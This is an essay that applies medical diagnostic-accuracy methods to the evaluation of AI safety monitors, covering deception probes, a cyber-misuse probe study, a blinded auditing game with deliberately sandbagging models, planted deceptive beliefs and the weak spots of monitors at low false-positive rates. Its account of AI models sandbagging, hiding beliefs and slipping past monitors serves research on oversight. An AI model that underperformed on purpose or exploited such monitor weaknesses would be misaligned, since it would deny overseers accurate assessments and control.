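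Poorly placed thresholds account for some of the probes' bad results. The probe that scored 0.52 had an AUC of 0.75, so it still ranked a lie above an honest answer about 75% of the time. Cooney and colleagues also traced part of an earlier success to a threshold. They replicated the probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, which had a reported sensitivity of 96% or more, and found that its sensitivity fell to 73.2% when they corrected an apparent error in how the published code set the threshold.

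### Planted behaviours

A laboratory can make its own positive specimen by adding a known amount of a substance to a clean sample, then check whether the assay finds that amount. AI researchers do something similar when they train a hidden behaviour into a model. They call the result a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies used in biology.

The comparison fails in one respect: a chemist knows exactly what is in the spiked sample, while an AI researcher knows only what the training rewarded. The model may have learned to produce certain words without the belief that would make them a lie. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of publicly available model organisms and found limited evidence of real beliefs in most of them. For three families, the developers had checked only the behaviour.

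A better approach is to plant a belief that affects how the model does other tasks. Cooney and colleagues trained models to believe that the user was a woman, or a man, and to deny knowing the user's gender. They then gave the models tasks such as translating "I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb form depends on the speaker's gender. A model that writes "je suis allée" is treating the user as a woman, even if it denies knowing. An earlier model that was supposed to believe the user was female still assumed a man 23% of the time. Cooney and colleagues' models assumed the intended gender 60% of the time when built on one base model and 78% when built on a newer one. Perfect consistency isn't expected, because a model can answer many of these questions without using the belief.

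Researchers can also train a model on invented documents that describe a world in which a false claim is true. Smith and colleagues cite research in which this implanted the belief only some of the time and worked less well for implausible claims. If researchers then train the model to conceal the belief, they remove some of the evidence that the model ever held it.

Better training also can't remove a circularity in this method. To prove that a model organism is lying, its makers must show that it believes something other than what it says, which is itself a form of lie detection. The test set therefore excludes lies that no existing method can reveal. Similarly, a study of a new cancer test that included only tumours visible on existing scans would provide little evidence about how well the test detects tumours those scans miss.

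A planted lie may also differ from a natural one. Cooney and colleagues produced their planted lies by having a model follow written instructions to hide something, then training it to do so without the instructions. They acknowledge that lying that arose elsewhere in training might look quite different inside the model.

### A blinded auditing game

Some of these difficulties disappear if the target condition is a behaviour that researchers can demonstrate. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports an exercise by the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to identify which ones were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, without knowing how the models had been trained.

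The two sandbagging models performed badly on some tasks unless the prompt contained a hidden password. The rules required the password to raise the score on at least one task by 10 percentage points or more, which proved that the model had the ability. This reference standard requires no judgement about what a model believes, and Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that such models may not think of themselves as sandbagging. Training could lower the three benign models' scores by no more than five points on any task in the game. The red team gave two of them strange habits to provoke false alarms.

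| Model | What the red team had done | Blue team's confidence in sandbagging, first phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks, in imitation of a weaker model | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on computer-security puzzles only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, with many double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, but switched languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
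| Yew | Benign copy of a small model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use deception probes. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It raised false alarms on all three benign models, and the only model it judged fit to deploy, Cedar, was not benign. The team's high confidence percentages are probably exaggerated, because it needed at least 90% confidence to win.

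The blue team's most instructive mistake was its judgment of Yew, a model identical to the team's trusted reference except for extra layers that did nothing. Because Yew seemed larger, the team expected more of it and found its ordinary failures suspicious. Knowing a patient's history can bias a doctor's reading of a scan in much the same way.

The deception probes did better than the team using them, because they gave Cedar clearly raised scores on many tasks and the team didn't trust them enough to act on this. Baobab's double negatives also triggered the probes, as the red team had intended. Maple's scores looked high only because the team had compared them with a small set of ordinary conversations, and they didn't look high against a larger set.

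In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. Training on a single correct answer raised Cedar's scores sharply, which exposed it as holding back. But the same training raised the score of Baobab, a benign model, by 10 points on hard science questions, so the team continued to suspect it. The team ran out of time to try the training on Yew or on Oak's puzzles, and ended up classifying two of the five models correctly. Later analysis showed that the training would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points, although giving Oak its password raised the score by only 13. The size of the improvement after training is therefore an unreliable measure of how much a model was holding back.

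These results can't establish a false positive rate. Three false alarms on three benign models are compatible with any true rate above about 29%, and the red team had designed two of the three to cause trouble. In an earlier trial game with simpler models, the blue team raised no false alarms. Taylor and colleagues say that ten models and one blue team are too few to estimate detection rates. The game is better evidence about the whole procedure, including how people weigh conflicting signs, which an accuracy study of a probe alone would not have measured.

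### What medicine does without a gold standard

Many diseases have no gold standard, the term doctors use for a reference standard that makes no errors. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) reviews the alternatives.

In a *panel diagnosis*, several experts decide each case from all the available information, usually with a yes or no. In an abstract in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers*, Jenniskens, Naaktgeboren and colleagues (2018) warn that requiring a yes or no can bias the estimated accuracy of a test, because it discards the experts' uncertainty about individual patients. When validating an AI monitor, labellers could record a probability for borderline requests instead.

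*Follow-up* means waiting to see what happens. *Symptom checkers*, a review of apps that suggest diagnoses, recommends that a panel look at each user's case after a set period, when the course of the illness is clearer. The panel can then also judge which advice would have been right.

A *composite reference standard* combines several imperfect tests by a rule fixed in advance, such as counting a patient as infected if either of two tests is positive. The rule must leave out the test under study to avoid incorporation bias. A composite can still give a misleading estimate of a test's accuracy. In the typhoid example, the test's true sensitivity was 80%, but its apparent sensitivity against the composite ranged from 52.5% to 75.4%, depending on how much its errors overlapped with those of the component tests.

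*Latent class analysis* treats the truth as unknown and estimates it, along with each test's accuracy, from the pattern of agreement among the tests. Three yes-or-no tests can produce eight combinations of results, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers. If the tests err independently, there are also seven unknowns: the prevalence and each test's sensitivity and specificity. The data are then enough to estimate all seven, but not to check whether the tests do err independently. More tests allow more complicated models, but Umemneku Chikere and colleagues cite studies in which models with different assumptions about shared errors fitted the data well and gave different estimates of the tests' accuracy.

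They advise against *discrepancy analysis*, in which researchers recheck only the cases where the test and the reference standard disagree. AI developers may well be tempted to do this because those labels look wrong. In the earlier example with independent errors, a perfect recheck of the disagreements would raise the monitor's apparent sensitivity from 75% to 91%, close to the true 90%. If the monitor and the reference standard made all the same errors, there would be no disagreements to recheck, and the monitor would keep its perfect score. Researchers therefore also need to check a random sample of the agreements.

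How much these methods can help depends on what the monitor is looking for.

| Method | Jailbreaks | Misuse | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel diagnosis | Good, if the panel knows the subject | Good for the content, poor for the purpose | Poor, unless the model states its intention |
| Follow-up | Seldom needed, except to check whether the help would work | The best option, but slow and incomplete | Possible if the model later acts against its words |
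| Composite standard | Useful for large test sets | Useful if it includes records from outside the conversation | The most promising, if the evidence is varied |
| Latent class analysis | Risky if all the tests are language models | Risky for the same reason | Very risky, since no test has a well-established link to the truth |

Jailbreaks are the easiest of these targets to judge, because the panel can read the model's answer and decide whether it gave help that the model was trained to refuse. Specialists may still disagree about how much detail makes an answer dangerous, so the developer needs a written policy and a measure of how often the specialists agree.

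Evidence from outside a conversation can help determine whether it involved misuse when the text alone is unclear. In Anthropic's review of contractors' conversations, records of who had produced each transcript explained nearly all of the alerts. A developer could also ask a customer for proof of permission to test a network, or look at what the same account did over the following weeks. For most users, the evidence will never be clear either way, and the absence of a known crime is weak evidence that a request was innocent.

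No single method is good enough to decide whether a model was being deceptive. A composite reference standard could combine the model's written reasoning, its behaviour when the same belief matters in an unrelated task, and any action that contradicts what it said. The composite would have to exclude the detector under test and its close relatives, such as another probe trained on the same examples. Latent class analysis is least suitable here, because several detectors that all responded to role-play would agree, and the analysis would treat their agreement as evidence that they had detected deception.

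## One monitor study checked against medicine's appraisal tools

Medical researchers have turned the known faults of accuracy studies into standard lists of questions, so readers don't have to spot each fault themselves. Two recent ones suit studies of AI safety monitors. STARD-AI lists what a study of a diagnostic AI system should report, and QUADAS-3 is a procedure for judging how far to trust an accuracy figure. A study can report every item on the STARD-AI list and still get a poor QUADAS-3 rating, for instance if it states that every patient had advanced disease.

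### STARD-AI and QUADAS-3

*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, September 2025) extends STARD (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy), a checklist that dates from 2003 and was last generally revised in 2015. Sounderajah and colleagues consulted more than 240 people to agree on the new version. According to *AUDIT-AI*, the protocol for a study of software that detects AI-written text, it has 40 items, of which 14 are new and four revised. The new items include who labelled the data and what experience they had, who is meant to use the test, and whether the target condition is distributed in the test set as it would be in the intended population. Older items cover the threshold, blinding, and how researchers handled missing or uncertain results.

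The *AUDIT-AI* protocol also applies the checklist outside medicine. It marks only three entries as not applicable to its detectors: the severity of disease, the alternative diagnoses of people without it, and adverse events. But even the first two have equivalents for a misuse monitor. Severity corresponds to how blatant the harmful requests are, and alternative diagnoses correspond to the harmless requests that resemble them.

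Whiting, Tomlinson and colleagues (2026), in *QUADAS-3*, ask a reviewer to begin by describing the *ideal test accuracy trial*, the study that would answer the reviewer's question without bias. It serves as a yardstick, so it need not be affordable. The reviewer then draws a flow diagram of the actual study, chooses the accuracy estimates that matter, and judges each of them in four domains:

- *Participants*: how people came to be in the study.
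- *Index test*: how the researchers ran and interpreted the test under evaluation.
- *Target condition*: how they decided who had it.
- *Analysis*: which results they counted, and how.

Reviewers rate every domain for risk of bias, and every domain except analysis for applicability, meaning how closely the people, the test and the condition match their question. With QUADAS-3, they rate each estimate separately, rather than the whole study as in the previous version, QUADAS-2, because one paper can contain both a sound estimate and a misleading one.

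### An ideal trial of a cyber-misuse monitor

Suppose we want to know how well a monitor detects customers who misuse a coding agent for cyberattacks, and whether it detects them in time to interrupt them. An ideal trial might go like this.

The developer enrols every session that outside customers start in a given month, before anyone knows which are harmful. The monitor scores each session live at a threshold fixed beforehand, and the developer records the time of every alert without acting on it. Two computer-security specialists read each session without seeing the scores. They use a published policy to decide whether and when the customer asked for or received prohibited help. If the purpose is unclear from the text, they look at account records and ask the customer for proof of permission to test the system. Sessions they still can't classify stay in the analysis as a separate group.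 An alert counts as a catch only if it comes before the harmful help is complete.

This trial would be too large to run in practice. If one session in 1,000 were harmful, it would need about 300,000 sessions to include 300 harmful ones. The specialists could save time by reading every flagged session and a random sample of the rest, but the sample would contain very few of the harmful sessions the monitor missed. If the monitor missed 30, a sample of 10,000 unflagged sessions would include one of them on average. Researchers therefore have good reason to use test sets with far more misuse than real traffic, and a reviewer has to judge how much this weakens the findings.

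### The Iris Cyber Probe study

Alfano and colleagues trained the Iris Cyber Probe, an activation probe with a memory, on the model Beam. Their November 2026 study of the probe is one of the most thorough of any monitor. They tested it on 6,282 traces, each the complete record of an AI agent's conversation and its use of software tools. The median trace was about 19,000 tokens long. Deployment supplied 3,277 of the traces, two vendors supplied 860, and 2,145 came from an automated red-teaming campaign in which one AI model tried to get harmful help from another.

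A language model judge split every trace into chunks, each covering one request, action or explanation, and labelled each chunk harmful or harmless. A trace counted as harmful if it contained at least one harmful chunk, and 45% of the traces did. The probe caught 93.1% of the harmful chunks in the test set, at a threshold chosen to flag at most 5% of the harmless traces in a separate validation set.

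STARD-AI calls for a cross-tabulation of the test's results against the reference standard. The paper has none, but its figures for whole traces are enough to construct one.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,660 | 188 | 2,848 |
| Not flagged | 168 | 3,266 | 3,434 |
| Total | 2,828 | 3,454 | 6,282 |

By trace, then, sensitivity was 94.1% and the false positive rate 5.4%.

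### Participants

The most obvious departure from the ideal trial is the high share of misuse. Even among the deployment traces, 1,459 of 3,277 were harmful. Ordinary coding work is very unlikely to contain that much cybercrime, so somebody presumably picked these traces because they looked suspicious or difficult, but Alfano and colleagues don't describe the selection. A high share of harmful traces makes nearly every alert in the table correct, though it does not in itself distort sensitivity or the false positive rate. But the selection could cause spectrum bias in either direction, depending on whether it favoured blatant or borderline cases.

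The probe did better on red-team traces than on deployment traces, so a study that used only red-team traces would have considerably overstated its performance. It caught 97.8% of the harmful red-team traces and 92.5% of the harmful deployment traces, and it wrongly flagged 2.5% of the harmless red-team traces and 6.9% of the harmless deployment traces. The gap in sensitivity was much wider at a stricter threshold, set to flag 1% of harmless validation traces, where the probe caught 92.1% of the harmful red-team traces and 72.7% of the harmful deployment traces.

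Alfano and colleagues also tested the probe on data other than their own, which many developers don't do. They used SWE-chat, a collection of real people's sessions with coding agents. The probe flagged 18 of its 3,217 harmless sessions (0.56%), about a twelfth of the rate on harmless deployment traces at the same threshold. These sessions are probably the closest thing in the study to the ideal trial's participants. The paper doesn't explain how the sessions were judged harmless, but this matters little here, because if a few did involve an attack, some of the 18 alerts may have been right.

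The probe did worse on isolated requests. The researchers tested it on 1,000 harmful requests about known attack techniques and 750 harmless questions about security, all from the public benchmark CyberSecEval. It caught 78.7% of the harmful requests, compared with 94.7% of the harmful requests inside the longer traces of the main test, and flagged 5.7% of the harmless questions. The probe had been trained on long sessions with agents, which differ from single questions without context. At low false positive rates, three general-purpose language models used as text monitors ranked the CyberSecEval requests slightly better than the probe.

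### Index test

Medical reviewers would find little to criticise in how the researchers ran the probe. They set the thresholds on validation data and kept them for every later test, even when the false alarm rate drifted from its target as a result. They used validation data, not test data, to choose among hundreds of configurations of the competing probes. They also kept related conversations together when splitting the data, so the test set would not contain near-copies of training material.

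Applicability is more doubtful, because the headline figure depends heavily on a threshold that a developer might not want. The monitor catches 93.1% of harmful chunks at that threshold but only 65.0% at the stricter one, which a company would need if it couldn't tolerate interrupting one in 20 harmless but difficult sessions.

The timing of alerts matters too, since the probe's purpose is to interrupt the model. This is when the first alert came in the 2,828 harmful traces:

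| First alert | Traces | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first harmful chunk | 279 | 10% |
| During the first harmful chunk | 1,586 | 56% |
| Later | 795 | 28% |
| Never | 168 | 6% |

The sensitivity of 94.1% counts all the late alerts as detections. Some would still be useful because they can prevent further help, but many might count as misses in the ideal trial. In the traces with early alerts, the probe may have detected where the conversation was heading, or it may have raised a false alarm before the conversation happened to turn harmful.

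### Target condition

The main medical objection would be that no human decided which chunks were harmful. A language model judged each chunk by working through a fixed series of policy questions, using the conversation up to that point. When an answer was uncertain, it went on to more specific questions or followed both branches, and it gave a label only if every branch led to the same one. This is more careful than asking a model once. The labels also had to exist before the probe could be trained on them, so the probe's scores can hardly have influenced the judge. But Alfano and colleagues do not report how often the model's labels matched those of human specialists. They also leave the model unnamed and print only an abridged version of the policy, so another team would be unable to reproduce the labels.

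The same procedure labelled the training data and the test data, which creates a risk close to incorporation bias. It also complicates the comparison with the text monitors, which had the policy in their instructions but were not trained on the judge's labels. Part of the probe's lead over them may come from its having been trained to match those labels.

The judge appears to have made some mistakes. The probe flagged 21.0% of the chunks that the judge had labeled harmless in harmful traces, but only 0.8% of the chunks in entirely harmless traces. When the researchers read flagged chunks from the first group, many appeared harmful. They left the labels and results unchanged, which avoided the bias of correcting labels only where the probe and judge disagreed. A blinded human check of a few hundred randomly chosen chunks would have been more informative.

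Medical reviewers also object to leaving out uncertain cases, but here the omission made almost no difference. Only 99 of 117,290 chunks had no label, and if all 99 had been harmful and the probe had missed every one, its sensitivity would have fallen from 93.1% to about 92.7%. The small number is a little worrying, though, because the text often doesn't show whether the user had permission, and human specialists would surely have left more than one chunk in 1,000 undecided. The judge seems to have given consistent labels even when it had no way of knowing the answer.

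### Analysis

Most of the accuracy figures have a standard error, which the researchers obtained by recalculating the result on 2,000 random resamples of the test data. They kept related conversations together in each resample, because treating them as independent would have made the results look too precise. The standard error for the 93.1% figure is half a percentage point. Alfano and colleagues acknowledge that these standard errors leave out the variation that would come from retraining the probe or choosing the threshold on different data. Some subgroups are also very small. The probe flagged 19.3% of the harmless traces from Gray Swan, an AI security company, which appears to be 11 out of 57.

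Whether detections are counted by chunk or by whole trace has a larger effect than any of this. The paper's abstract reports that the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, against 72.7% for Kimi K3, a large language model used as a text monitor. By whole trace, the probe caught 94.1% and Kimi K3 caught 92.6%, so the lead shrinks from about 20 points to 1.5. At the same settings, the probe also flagged more of the harmless chunks, 10.8% against 7.2%. It was still better at finding the harmful parts of a conversation over the whole range of low false positive rates, which a system needs to do to steer the model mid-conversation. A developer who only wants to know which sessions a person should read has little reason to prefer the probe for its accuracy, though it needs far less computation.

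A QUADAS-3 reviewer would therefore have to rate these estimates separately. The reviewer would probably rate the 93.1% as having a high risk of bias because of how the traces were chosen and labeled. The 0.56% for ordinary coding sessions is more trustworthy because it depends much less on selection and labeling.

### The deception workshop's principles

AI researchers have begun to write their own criteria. *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (2026) describes a meeting in San Francisco on 13 February 2026 where roughly 25 researchers debated and voted on principles for evaluating methods that detect deception. They voted five of these "must-haves". All five also make sense for a misuse monitor, and most have a close counterpart in STARD-AI.

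| Must-have | Closest STARD-AI requirement | In the Iris study |
|---|---|---|
| Establish ground truth | Describe the reference standard and the reason for choosing it | Detailed account of the labelling, but no agreement with human specialists |
| Document key assumptions | None that is close | Needs access to Beam's activations; covers one fixed policy |
| Evaluate transfer across distributions | Say how an outside dataset differs from the training data | Several outside tests, at unchanged thresholds |
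| Specify the target phenomenon | State the intended use and define a positive result on the reference standard | Harmful requests and harmful help, under an abridged policy |
| Specify the evaluated inputs | Give the source of the data and the rules for including it | Sources and numbers, but not the selection of deployment traces |

"Document key assumptions" means stating which changes, such as a new model architecture, would make the method stop working. The workshop was right to put this near the top, because a model update can make a probe much less reliable. Participants also valued testing a method on models of different ability and describing what it actually measures, but they did not want to criticise researchers for leaving these out.

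The medical tools are stricter about how researchers conduct and analyse a study. None of the five must-haves mentions blinding, missing results, confidence intervals or commercial interests, all of which STARD-AI covers. Commercial interests are relevant to the Iris study, in which a company tested its own monitor on its own model. The workshop was also divided over whether researchers must state their intended balance between false positives and false negatives. Seven votes were for a must-have, five for a nice-to-have and two for neither. Under STARD-AI, researchers should always define their threshold and give the reason for it.

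Participants voted to drop a principle about robustness to optimisation pressure, which here means training a model against the detector until the model learns to avoid alerts. Two people voted to make the principle a must-have, five a nice-to-have and nine neither. One discussion group wrote, "we would like to kill this one." Their main reason was that the question is a large research project, too much to expect from every paper that introduces a method. Somebody suggested a less demanding rule, under which researchers would only have to say whether they claim their detector is safe to train against.

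The vote is defensible for research papers, but it would be a poor precedent for monitors in use, where customers also apply pressure. The workshop did agree that a developer making safety claims about a deployed model must meet a higher standard than a paper exploring a new technique. STARD-AI has no item on the subject either.

Alfano and colleagues replayed 1,282 successful attacks that Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, had made on Beam. The probe flagged all but 87 by the end of the model's answer. For 16 of the 88 kinds of harmful behaviour that Shade had attempted, the probe missed at least one successful attack. Shade had received no feedback from the probe, so the replay measures how well the probe catches attacks that weren't designed to evade it.

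### What reporting checklists have achieved

STARD's record in medicine is a reason for modest expectations. Reviewers compared more than 1,100 accuracy studies with the 2015 checklist and found that the average study reported about 53% of the items. Earlier reviews had put the figure for the original checklist at about 51%, and reporting did not clearly improve over time.

Requiring authors to submit a completed checklist seems to improve reporting somewhat. The journal *Radiology* began requiring this in 2016, and the median number of items reported in its accuracy studies rose from 18 out of 29 in 2015 to 19.5 in 2019. But the average in *European Radiology*, which only recommended the checklist, also rose over those years, from 15.1 items to 16.3, so some of the gain in *Radiology* might have happened without the requirement.

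The improvement was also uneven. The share of *Radiology* papers with a diagram of how patients moved through the study rose from 38% to 96%, and many more papers explained how they had selected their patients. Yet in 2019 only 3 of 27 papers justified their sample size, and only 3 printed the two-by-two table from which a reader can recalculate everything else. Fewer than a third explained how they had handled missing or uncertain results. Authors seem to have added what was easy to add. Completing a checklist doesn't guarantee full reporting either. One team that filled in *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* for a test based on sound recordings left blank the lines for sample size, registration, funding and access to data.

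All of these figures measure reporting, and a fully reported study can still be badly biased. Better reporting mainly helps people judge a study afterwards. Anyone can apply QUADAS-3 to a monitor without the developer's cooperation, but if the developer hasn't said how it selected its deployment traces, the reviewer can only guess how much the selection affected the result. Medical journals can refuse a paper until its authors supply such details, but many studies of monitors appear as preprints or on company websites, where no editor can insist on them.

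## Calculations of what an alert means when misuse is rare

Even a study that satisfies every item on those checklists gives only a monitor's sensitivity and false positive rate. To judge how likely an alert is to be true, a reviewer also needs to know how common misuse is. In the earlier table of 10,000 conversations, one in 100 was harmful and 44% of alerts were true. Serious misuse of a general chatbot is probably far rarer, though outsiders can only guess at the rate.

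The formula given earlier for positive predictive value follows from Bayes' rule. Let $H$ mean that a conversation is harmful and $A$ that the monitor raises an alert. There are two ways to calculate the share of conversations that are both harmful and flagged. One is to multiply the share that are harmful, $P(H)$, by the monitor's sensitivity, $P(A \mid H)$. The other is to multiply the share that the monitor flags, $P(A)$, by the share of alerts that are true, $P(H \mid A)$. Both must give the same answer, so

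$$P(H \mid A) = \frac{P(A \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(A)}$$

Some of the alerts in $P(A)$ come from harmful conversations and the rest from harmless ones. Suppose a monitor has 90% sensitivity and a 0.5% false positive rate, and one conversation in 10,000 is harmful. Then

$$P(H \mid A) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.0001}{0.9 \times 0.0001 + 0.005 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.018$$

In a million conversations, this monitor flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones and about 5,000 harmless ones, so 1.8% of its alerts are true. Perfect sensitivity would raise this share to just 2.0%, while cutting the false positive rate to a tenth of its current value would raise it to 15%. The table gives the share of alerts that are true at other rates, with sensitivity still at 90%.

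| Harmful conversations | False positive rate 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.005% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 65% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 15% | 64% | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.8% | 15% | 64% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2% | 1.8% | 15% |

When harm becomes ten times rarer, the false positive rate has to fall to a tenth of what it was to keep the predictive value the same.

Published evaluations rarely show this effect because their test sets contain so many attacks. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations of detectors for compromised or misbehaving AI agents. Attacks or anomalies made up 16 to 86% of the test samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share. One of Abbasi et al.'s own detectors had an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.879, but only 7.6% of its alerts would be true if 2% of sessions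 were attacks, and only 0.4% if 0.1% were.

The choice of harmless sessions affected the detector's predictive value about as much as the rarity of attacks did. With the attack rate still at 2%, the same detector's predictive value was 11.7% when all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% when all were chosen to be difficult.

### The polygraph report

The closest precedent is the polygraph, which records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. US agencies used it to question suspects after a crime and to screen their own staff for spies. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) examined whether the evidence justified this screening, particularly at the Department of Energy's laboratories.

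The report's central example is a polygraph with an AUC of 0.90, used to screen 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies. That AUC is generous, because the National Research Council found a median of 0.86 in laboratory studies and believed those studies overestimated accuracy in the field. The last column shows how the same test would perform on 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty.

| Threshold | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Share of failures who are spies | Share of failures who are guilty, among suspects |
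|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 of 10 | 1,598 of 9,990 | 0.5% | 83% |
| Set to avoid false alarms | 2 of 10 | 39 of 9,990 | 4.9% | 98% |

At the first threshold, the agency has to investigate 1,606 people to find eight spies. At the second, it misses eight of the ten spies. Passing at the second threshold means very little, since 0.08% of those who pass are spies, compared with 0.1% of all employees. Yet the National Research Council found that security officials widely believed anyone who passed was cleared of suspicion. It worried that this belief would lead agencies to relax other precautions.

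This arithmetic leaves out other problems with screening. An examiner investigating a known incident can ask a specific question, such as whether the suspect saw the victim on Monday, but an examiner screening staff has to ask something broader, such as whether they ever gave secrets to an unauthorised person, and honest people may disagree about what counts. The council refused to apply its accuracy results to screening because all 57 studies it used concerned specific incidents, mostly mock crimes.

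The council concluded that polygraph tests about specific incidents could distinguish lies from truth "well above chance, though well below perfection", at least in people untrained in beating them. It judged the polygraph too inaccurate to rely on for staff screening. It accepted that screening might still deter spies or prompt confessions, but this would depend on whether people believed the polygraph worked, not on its accuracy. In October 2006 the Department of Energy stopped screening applicants and employees by polygraph without specific cause (Cumming 2007, *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*).

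Running a misuse monitor on all traffic is equivalent to staff screening. If a developer ran the same monitor only on accounts that investigators had already linked to an attack, a much larger share of its alerts would be true. Good results in such investigations would therefore be weak evidence that the monitor is useful on all traffic.

### Two-stage testing

When a test has a low predictive value, doctors usually follow a positive result with a more accurate test, such as a biopsy after a suspicious mammogram. The council said the polygraph had no such follow-up test.

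Suppose a second monitor, with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate, reads only the conversations that the first one flagged. The probability that a conversation flagged by both is misuse depends on whether the second monitor makes its mistakes independently of the first.

| Out of a million conversations | Harmful ones flagged | Harmless ones flagged | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
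| First stage alone | 90 | 5,000 | 1.8% |
| Both stages, independent errors | 81 | 50 | 62% |
| Both stages, if the second repeats a fifth of the first's false alarms | 81 | 1,000 | 7.5% |

*Agentic Security* (2026) explains the calculation using odds. Each independent stage multiplies the odds of harm by its positive likelihood ratio, which is 180 for the first monitor and 90 for the second. If the second monitor flags a fifth of the harmless conversations it receives, its ratio for the conversations it receives is 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. A second stage that always copied the first would have a ratio of 1, so its alerts would leave the odds unchanged.

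Total sensitivity falls to 81%, because the first stage misses 10 of the 100 harmful conversations and the second misses 9 of the remaining 90. Sensitivity falls less when both monitors tend to miss the same conversations. If the second monitor would miss only the 10 conversations that the first had already missed, total sensitivity would stay at 90%.

Language models seem to share many of their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were logically related, with the majority view of 100 people as the reference standard. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, and a standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent votes:

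$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

Here $k$ is the number of models and $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation. Even an unlimited number of similar models would count as only about 2.6 votes.

The overlap can be greater for confident mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models graded items that another kind of grading model had confidently got wrong. They gave the same wrong answer in 86.5% of their verdicts, compared with 47.9% expected from their general tendencies. Neither experiment concerned misuse, but they make a one-fifth overlap look plausible, and perhaps too low for two similar models. A developer can measure the overlap by running the second monitor on several hundred of the first one's confirmed false alarms.

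Stages that use different inputs may share fewer errors. Kramár and colleagues combined an activation probe with a prompted Gemini model, much as Anthropic's deployed Constitutional Classifiers combine a probe with a text classifier. Their system used the probe's score alone when it was very high or very low, and used Gemini in the other 8% or so of cases. The combination had a lower weighted error than either part alone, though the error bars were wide. The calculations in the table don't apply exactly to this design, because a very high probe score triggers an alert without a second check.

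The first stage also limits what the whole system can catch. *Escalate or Close* (2026) reports tests on web attacks, including a family the detectors had not trained on, called traversal, which tries to reach files outside the permitted folders. One model that read every request escalated 99% of the traversal attacks for closer examination. When a simpler model screened the traffic first and passed on only the most suspicious 20%, the share fell to 79% or 19%, depending on the screening model.

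### What the area under the curve hides

Most of the ROC curve covers false positive rates too high for live traffic. Rates below 0.1% take up a thousandth of the horizontal axis, so a monitor that caught no misuse at those rates could still have an AUC of 0.999.

A more typical monitor does better, but its sensitivity still falls quickly. The table assumes that the scores of harmful and harmless conversations follow two bell curves of equal width, as in the National Research Council's polygraph calculations.

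| AUC | Sensitivity at a 1% false positive rate | At 0.1% | At 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50% | 22% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 58% | 33% |
| 0.999 | 98% | 90% | 74% |

Real scores can be much less regular. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) reports on jailbreak detectors that use a model's internal activity. For one family of attacks on Llama 2, sensitivity rose from 11% to 100% as the false positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. For the same family on a Mistral model, sensitivity ranged from 0 to 100% depending on which reference prompts the researchers sampled, while the AUC stayed fairly stable. For several attack families, sensitivity was substantially lower than the bell-curve model predicts from the AUC.

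Weaker detectors can be almost useless when misuse is rare. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), five deception probes had AUCs of 0.57 to 0.72 on unfamiliar data. At a 1% false positive rate, they caught 2% to 8% of the deceptive answers.

Developers should therefore report sensitivity at several low false positive rates, such as 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, and at the threshold they intend to use. An ROC curve with a logarithmic horizontal axis shows the same range of false positive rates.

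Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) partly follow this approach in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*. They reject the F1 score because it changes with the share of harmful items in the test set, and report sensitivity at a false positive rate of at most 10%. That limit is far too high for rare misuse. If one conversation in 10,000 were harmful, a monitor with a 10% false positive rate would raise about 1,000 false alarms for every true one, even if it caught every harmful conversation.

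Developers can report predictive value too, but a single number can be misleading when nobody knows the base rate of misuse. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends calculating predictive value over a plausible range of base rates, and separately for kinds of request whose rates differ.

### How many harmless items a test needs

A low false positive rate takes a lot of data to establish. If the true rate is $f$, the chance of seeing no false alarms among $n$ independent harmless items is $(1-f)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

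$$(1-f)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Under what medical statisticians call the rule of three, a developer needs about 6,000 harmless items without a false alarm to support a false positive rate of at most 0.05%, and about 60,000 to support a rate of at most 0.005%.

These are minimum numbers, because a good monitor may well raise a false alarm or two. Supporting a limit of 0.05% takes about 9,500 items with one false alarm and about 21,000 with five. A monitor with a true rate of exactly 0.05% would have only a 5% chance of processing 6,000 items without a false alarm. With a true rate of 0.01%, the chance would be 55%.

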